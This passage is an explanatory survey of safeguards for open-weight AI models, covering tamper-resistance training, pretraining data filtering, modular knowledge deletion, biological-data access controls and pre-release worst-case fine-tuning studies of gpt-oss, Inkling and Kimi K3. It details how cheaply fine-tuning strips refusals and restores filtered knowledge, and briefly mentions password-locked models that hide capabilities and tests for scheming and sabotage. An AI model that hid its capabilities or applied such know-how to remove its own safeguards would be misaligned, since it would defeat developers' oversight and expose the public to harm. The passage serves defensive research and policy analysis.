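Booster simulates one step of an attacker's fine-tuning and TAR simulates 64, but a real attacker may take thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) tests whether simulating longer attacks helps. Simulating hundreds of steps before every correction to the model would take far too much computing, so its method, PATCHER, reuses each simulated attack many times.

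PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, δ, records where the attack moved the weights. The program then makes 1,000 corrections to the original model, and at each one it tries to make this quantity smaller:

α·L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the model's error on examples of safe answers. The first term measures this error for the model as it would be after the attack, and the second measures it for the current model. With α at 0.5, both terms count equally. After 1,000 corrections, the program simulates a new attack on the improved model, and it runs the whole cycle 15 times.

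The mathematical argument for longer rehearsals concerns the error in these corrections, meaning how far they depart from the ones that would best protect the model after a real attack. Under some simplifying assumptions, the study shows that

relative error ≤ η·[M₁·T_test + M₂·G·(T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the rehearsal, and η is the size of each step. M₁, M₂ and G are constants that describe how steeply the model's errors change. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second part, which disappears once the rehearsal is as long as the attack. The first part grows with the length of the attack whatever the developer does. Reusing δ adds only to the smaller terms, but in one test, harmful answers rose from 8.8% to 18.2% when the program used each δ for 1,000 corrections instead of 200.

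The main experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table shows the share of requests in one safety test that produced harmful answers after this fine-tuning.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the rehearsals | 56.0% | 18.2% |
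| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The first row shows a large improvement, and the model could still learn mathematics about as well as before. The last row shows how much the protection depends on the rehearsal resembling the attack. PATCHER made little difference with the third collection, and a developer can't know what data a stranger will use. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

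Lengthening the rehearsals from 50 to 300 steps helped a good deal, but lengthening them further helped much less. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which is a small increase for a developer who only has to run it once. Booster and TAR both took longer.

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, with 91.2% harmful answers in the first row's setting. That figure should be treated with some caution, since people who propose a new method have little reason to make competing methods perform as well as they can. Other researchers also need to repeat PATCHER's results, given what happened to RepNoise and TAR.

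### The value of a partial barrier

Supporters of this research can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Qi and colleagues compare this with how safes are rated. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The expert would get in with more time or better tools, but the safe is still worth buying, and the buyer knows how much protection it gives. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence against a limited threat can be useful if its developers state the limits.

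For a model, the equivalent of the 15 minutes is very cheap. By the arithmetic used earlier for legal text, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, with 32 examples of 500 tokens in each step, takes about ten minutes on one H100 and costs about 50 cents. Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. Larger models cost more per step, but someone able to run one could probably afford a few hundred steps.

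The remaining obstacles are skill, patience and data. Hossain and colleagues searched many settings to find the worst case for each model, so someone who tried only once might well fail. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the need for suitable training data would hold people back.

Such obstacles would probably keep some casual misusers from retraining a model. But once one capable person retrains it and shares the result, casual misusers can use that version. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Qi and colleagues argue that where misuse could do critical harm, failing to stop determined adversaries amounts to failing to prevent the harm.

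The reply is stronger when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by accident. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts isn't trying to get around refusals, so it has no reason to download a model without them. If a few harmful examples slip into its data unnoticed, the training is closer to TamperBench's weakened attack, against which Booster did very well on one model. Another defence, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. But RepNoise failed even with harmless data, so a developer who wants protection against accidents has to test for it separately.

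Training a model to resist fine-tuning also makes it less capable for honest users. Booster lowered the Llama 3 chat model's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 with tuned settings. Even 8 points is a lot to lose for a safeguard that holds only against mild attacks and that a determined misuser can remove for a few dollars.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could improve resistance training by training against a wider range of attacks or by running it for much longer, perhaps during pretraining itself. They also acknowledge that training applied after pretraining may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge. Models that never saw the material have resisted fine-tuning for longer, and Casper and colleagues suggest studying how these models differ internally to design better training objectives.

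## Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering keeps unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start, whereas unlearning and resistance training begin with a model that already contains it. The developer has to decide to filter early, because filtering can't be applied to a finished model, and correcting a bad filter means paying to pretrain the model again.

### Building a filter and an unfiltered twin

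Several leading developers have said they filter their pretraining data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The paper comes from researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and describes the whole process.

The researchers wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little about biological threats. They sorted hundreds of millions of documents automatically in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms typical of the unwanted subject. More than 90% contained too few of these terms to raise suspicion and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then rated the remaining documents by their content,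 and the researchers removed those it rated as probably unwanted. The sorting took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search caught, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final phase. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and dropped 5% of that phase's data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous biology documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

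The researchers then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The computing for one such model would now cost about $47,000, assuming six operations per parameter per token. One model, the unfiltered twin, had the same design and amount of training as the others but used the complete data. The filtered models were trained twice on some of the permitted text to reach the same number of tokens. Any clear difference between a filtered model and the twin should therefore come from the missing documents.

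On the multiple-choice test of expert biology from the unlearning experiments, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that version. When they saw the options together, they scored below the twin but above models with a strong safeguard added after pretraining. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall loss.

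These models were weak by current standards. The researchers trained only until the twin answered half of the original biology questions correctly. A leading developer trains on far more text, so a filter with the same error rate would let through more unwanted material.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, to improve on filtering alone. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned from the false documents what right answers tend to look like.

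### The cost of 10,000 steps

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the model processes unwanted text. A law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on contracts is therefore unlikely to restore knowledge of hazardous biology by accident.

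Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. It calculates from the reported running times that one full fine-tuning run took about ten hours on an Nvidia H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. At $5 an hour, that is about $50. The six-operations rule gives a similar figure, about nine hours on an H100. Undoing the filter thus costs roughly a thousandth as much as pretraining the model.

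The estimate assumes that the person already has a suitable collection of text and the knowledge to fine-tune a language model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may have neither.

Circuit breaking helped stop models from using a passage that contained the answer, which filtering alone can't do. Filtered models with circuit breaking were also harder to attack in several other ways, but no combination withstood every attack tested.

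### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

Refusal training and unlearning leave most of the knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to bring it out. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, someone fine-tuning the model has to supply it, and the model has to process enough text to learn it.

How much longer restoring the missing knowledge takes varies a good deal between experiments. Shilov and colleagues trained small models, with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. After unlearning, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to get back to the level of an unfiltered one. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry as well needed 92 million.

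The advantage was much smaller in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which then needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had unlearned medicine. This may be partly because a good deal of medical information remained in the data, since medical facts also appear in documents on other subjects.

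### Filtering words instead of documents

OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep such passages or throw away the useful text around them.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. This is a fair imitation of the real problem, since hazardous knowledge is also closely related to useful knowledge. They had a classifier label individual tokens as medical or not. In one version of their method, the model still saw the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

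The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The model trained with placeholders also needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the one that had unlearned medicine.

A filtered model may not know enough about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that filtering tokens lets a model distinguish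 words it has learned from words it hasn't. That would let it refuse a whole subject but not separate dangerous questions from harmless ones within it.

### Knowledge in parts that a developer can delete

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and labels for billions of tokens will contain mistakes. Shilov and colleagues instead trained the model on everything but confined what it learned about one subject to a small part of the network, which they then deleted. The idea, called gradient routing, goes back to 2024 work by Cloud and others.

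Before training, the developer reserves a few units in each layer for the sensitive subject. When the training program processes a text labelled as biology, it calculates a correction for every weight but applies only the corrections to the reserved units' weights. On some of the text labelled as harmless, it switches the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains the whole network on the remaining text, including anything with an uncertain label. After training, the developer sets the reserved units' weights to zero.

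This approach works despite missing labels because the reserved units gradually specialise and then absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology texts too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

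On Wikipedia, the method removed biology knowledge more thoroughly than either filter and preserved more medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did. Restoring biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with the stricter filter. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. It gives each sensitive subject a module of its own. The part of each layer that contains the modules computes

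h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the general part and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer leaves that module in and 0 if the developer takes it out. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run yields 16 different versions of a model. A vetted laboratory could have the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. To get the same choice by filtering, a developer would have to pretrain 16 models.

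Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same level. With accurate labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half of the training data had no labels, filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, so filtering had kept out fairly little of that knowledge. Deleting modules lowered the score to 0.60.

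The durability tests were mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their main models on only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that more data would restore part of the removed ability. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Rathi and Radford, like Roland and colleagues, found that the gap between a model with restricted knowledge and an unfiltered one of the same size widened as models grew. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues also reported that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones.

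For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers. Someone who downloaded the weights would then have to teach the model the missing subject, much as with a filtered model. The developer would have to guard the deleted modules, because anyone who obtained one could put it back without training the model.

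No company is known to do this yet. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the research, which the company contributed to, and says that none of its production models use the method and that they may never do so. It also says that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, a difficulty that data filtering shares.

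### Protein and genome models

Filtering is the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones, much as a text model learns to predict words. Genome models work similarly on DNA. Researchers use both kinds to study diseases and design medicines. These models are small compared with the leading chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights.

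Biological models don't hold conversations, so teaching them to refuse a request would make little sense. Some developers have instead left data on viruses out of the training set. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from the genome model's training data, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins from their protein model's data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

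Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, and Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning Evo 2 could restore some of the ability that filtering its training data was meant to prevent. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, add that the model's predictive ability is still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

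But without a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, nobody could say how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald and colleagues therefore pretrained their own protein models on filtered and unfiltered data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each filter removed everything the next narrower one did, and more. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people. The researchers then tested how well the models could fill gaps in proteins, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts far apart in a protein's sequence touch when it folds.

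Filtering all viral proteins out of the training data made models of every size worse at filling gaps in viral proteins. Results on other proteins hardly changed. Only the two largest models, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins. Models with 150 million or more parameters became 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points worse at predicting contacts.

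The effect grew with model size mainly because the filtered models improved less as they got larger. On the mutation test, a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the order found in laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. Scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23 for both.

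Wider filters worked better, but not in proportion to how much they removed. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it had only about 1.6 times the effect on the model's ability to fill gaps in viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on proteins left out of the training data, until each model matched its unfiltered counterpart. The table gives the cost of this fine-tuning for models trained with the widest filter, at the study's price of $4 per H100 hour.

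| Parameters | Filling gaps in viral proteins | Predicting mutations in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

At the rental price of $2.95 used earlier, the highest figure would be $58. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at filling gaps in non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of what they had regained on viral ones.

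The researchers had expected larger models to recover with less data. Larger models learned more from each step, but they also had more to catch up on, because their counterparts trained on unfiltered data knew more about viruses. Recovery took roughly 0.1% of the pretraining computing at 150 million parameters and 0.3% at 3 billion, by the six-operations rule. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing needed could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

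That is possible, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models, where the share of pretraining compute needed for recovery fell as models grew. They gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study went beyond 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear which trend would hold for a leading model.

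The averages also hide a large imbalance between virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a single family accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in filling gaps, counting only families with enough test proteins. On the mutation test, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss, and two other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models were best at this family, which makes sense because filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. Because of the imbalance, a good average result gives little assurance about any particular virus. The imbalance does not explain the low recovery cost, because performance on the other families came back at about the same cost when the researchers left this one out of the fine-tuning data.

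Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less time than the developers of the original protein model trained theirs. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it. Their tests measure how well a model predicts features of viral proteins. Nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to an ability to cause harm.

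### Access to the missing data

The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing data. For protein models this makes little difference, because most of the relevant data is public. The same would be true of an assistant whose developer had filtered out tax law, since governments publish their tax codes. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, or perhaps anyone with a coding agent that can, could restore that knowledge for about the price of a textbook. When the missing data is public, filtering still prevents accidents and deters people unwilling to go to the trouble of fine-tuning, but it can't stop someone determined.

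Cheap computing is of little use by itself if the data isn't public. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this when they filtered out only some families of viruses. The model lost ability mostly on those families, and didn't readily make up for it with what it had learned about others. They see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to data. Such controls would not be a complete barrier, since fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral data also recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins.

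New biological data is also much harder to get than computing time, because producing it takes laboratories, money and trained people. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the most hazardous biological data before AI developers can obtain it. The proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. At higher levels, researchers would have to prove their identity, get approval for a particular use or pass screening in advance.

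For the two highest levels, the data would stay in secure computing facilities. Researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Some health databases already work this way. If researchers trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they could not take the weights out. This rule is essential because someone who downloaded a model trained on restricted data would have much of the benefit of the data without seeing it.

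An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government funding. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for early genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Science*.

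The proposal could also make it easier to publish models, because a developer has less reason to keep the weights closed if others can't get the data needed to undo a filter. A January 2026 report described in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) suggests restricting biological AI tools themselves, which would mean giving up open release for the riskiest of them.

Scientists have good reasons to be wary of data controls, since open sharing speeds up research. In the United States, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore guarantee deadlines and a right of appeal, and they would lift restrictions on data about pathogens that are causing a serious outbreak. That exception would have to take effect quickly, because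 sharing data is most urgent while a disease is spreading.

The scheme also assumes that the results of certain laboratory experiments matter most in giving a model dangerous abilities, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models do well without them. If models can learn enough from the simpler kinds of data that are already plentiful, the levels would need revision. The rules would also have to apply in every country with significant biological research, since a dataset published in one country is available in the others.

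The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only newly created data. It could keep future discoveries out of reach of people who fine-tune open models, but it would not make it harder to restore what Maiwald and colleagues filtered out, because those proteins are already in public databases.

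## Testing the worst case before weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on any of these safeguards surviving determined fine-tuning. But it can fine-tune the model before release, see how dangerous the result is, and withhold the weights if necessary.

### Which model to assess

Developers have often assessed open-weight models by reporting how often they refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI, object that this tests only the released version, when an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing or to become better at causing harm. In simplified form, the quantity they want to estimate is

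W(m, B) = max C(d)

where C(d) is the dangerous capability of a derivative d, and the maximum covers every derivative of the model m that someone could make with a budget of B. Nobody can try them all, so a test can only give a lower bound on W. A test of the shipped model alone may give a very low one, as the password-locked models showed.

The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a test that asks for long answers about biological threats, because it refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20%. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model, it scored higher than the experts.

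### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The tests also addressed whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

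"High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was nowhere near High in that category and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

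The researchers imagined a capable adversary who had a strong training system, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A million dollars would buy about 340,000 H100 hours at the rental price used earlier. The researchers played this adversary using OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, or in cybersecurity, with practice challenges. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

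They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had judged below High, and of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
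| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still couldn't find errors in laboratory protocols as well as human experts, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

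Fine-tuning helped very little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking contests and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, which could be due to chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve the score by removing refusals. Web access hardly helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which earlier training was already meant to correct. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

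OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. On the second question, the researchers found that some public model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning. They wrote that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them. They also said these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

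### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because o3 was itself near the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had done better than the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was finding errors in protocols, where the baseline was 54%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in the outside tests, so it is not far below the threshold either, and the case for calling it safe depends heavily on that one laboratory skill.

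OpenAI hasn't published the threshold either. METR asked for clear criteria, and the company replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to keep the weights closed.

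Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for the abilities that matter. A model that spots a mistake in a written protocol may be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing for reasons they can't describe. And a model might help a novice in ways that none of the tests measure. The hacking challenges included many on cryptography but none on previously unknown flaws in real software.

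The researchers did not try some things that a determined adversary could have tried. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. The researchers did not train the model on the removed documents, although they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. They thought large gains unlikely because o4-mini, which had learned from the full amount of biology data, did no better on biology tests once they had trained it to stop refusing. That evidence is indirect and comes from a different model. Training on the removed documents would have been a more direct test, and OpenAI was the only organisation certain to have them.

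METR's review was narrow as well. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days and with data it could obtain. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI at least partly addressed all six recommendations METR considered urgent. One of the changes corrected a version of the protocol test that had overestimated the models' scores. But OpenAI carried out only two of the six extra evaluations METR suggested. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

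OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider people with more resources than the imagined adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model at great expense for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could start from that version and benefit from the start-up's data and spending.

The comparison soon went out of date. On the day of release, o3 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model in biology, since the company was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. Open models have also improved. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, found that China's open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. As stronger open models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what someone planning misuse could get elsewhere.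 But its own worst case can only get worse, because people can fine-tune it with better methods and data than existed in 2025.

OpenAI relied on the estimate again in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss derivatives that sort text according to a written policy. It reasoned that the earlier work also covered these models because their training had included no extra biology or cybersecurity data. This seems fair, since anyone who wanted to misuse them could just as well have started from gpt-oss, but the same reasoning would not apply to a derivative that had learned relevant skills.

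### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, its first open model, on July 15, 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Two weeks after the release, the lab described how it had assessed Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small.

The company's own tests covered ordinary misuse, dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Both models performed in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, while Apollo Research looked for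 scheming and sabotage.

The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The card gives no scores for these versions, but it reports the company's overall conclusion that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already offered.

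Without the scores, a reader can't tell how much more capable Inkling became or how close it came to the best open models. Suppressing refusals shows only what a model can already do. OpenAI went further and trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks, which let it compare the shipped model with one trained to do harm. A reader of the Inkling model card can't make that comparison.

The card does give scores for the shipped model's refusals. Inkling refused 78% of harmful requests on FORTRESS, a test about weapons and violence, more than any of the five open models it was compared with. The score is useful to a business that wants to run Inkling unchanged, but it has little bearing on what someone could do after removing the refusals.

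Customers can also fine-tune Inkling through Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service. This matters because most people have far less than the 2 terabytes or so of GPU memory needed just to run the full model. The company said in its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affected safety behaviour, although anyone could already download the weights.

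The company changed the order for its next model, Inkling 2 Small, which it launched with closed weights on November 5, 2026. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing was complete. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but couldn't download the result.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

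OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked whether a release would add much to the risk from models that were already public. Expressed in terms of capability, the added amount is

A = W(new model, B) − W(best public model, B)

If A is close to zero, someone who wants to misuse the new model gains little from it, because a public model would work about as well after the same effort.

There is a good case for this standard. Nobody can withdraw a model that is already public, so keeping a similar one closed would offer little protection and would deny researchers and businesses a model they could inspect and adapt. The standard is also practical. Testers can run two models through the same tests and see which does better, but they don't know enough to convert a score into a probability of serious harm.

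Measuring A properly means fine-tuning both models, but OpenAI fine-tuned only its own, saying it lacked the capacity to do the same for each comparison model. This makes the other models look weaker than they could be and so overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which errs on the side of caution. But OpenAI may not have found the worst version of gpt-oss, which would make A look too small.

Capability scores also do not measure some reasons someone might prefer a new model, such as low running costs or ease of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines accepted that matching existing models in dangerous capabilities was not enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, accessibility or ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

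A more serious objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers regard an advance of four points on some test as too small to matter. The first model to gain four points is released, and the next developer compares its model with that one. After ten such releases, the best public model is 40 points better, though no developer has released anything it considered a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues also warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of small steps could otherwise bring open models to High capability or beyond.

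The standard also lets the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone. Once one company has published a dangerous model, every other company can truthfully say that its similar model adds little. If a developer judges its model too risky to release, waiting for the baseline to rise may be enough to make the model acceptable.

The baseline is moving quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 on its general index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines had first shown less than four months earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), publishing the weights would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. At least one Chinese open-weight model would still score higher, so the added-risk standard would give no reason to withhold the weights, at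 least on general ability.

A fixed upper limit would stop this drift. OpenAI used one alongside the relative comparison when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High. Thinking Machines wrote that it based its decision mainly on added risk because its models were not at the frontier. That was reasonable for Inkling, but it offers little guidance for a model as good as the best closed ones. However, a fixed limit works only if other developers keep to it. A company that withholds a model while its competitors release theirs gives up the benefits of openness without preventing much harm.

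### Kimi K3 and the government testers

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In between, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

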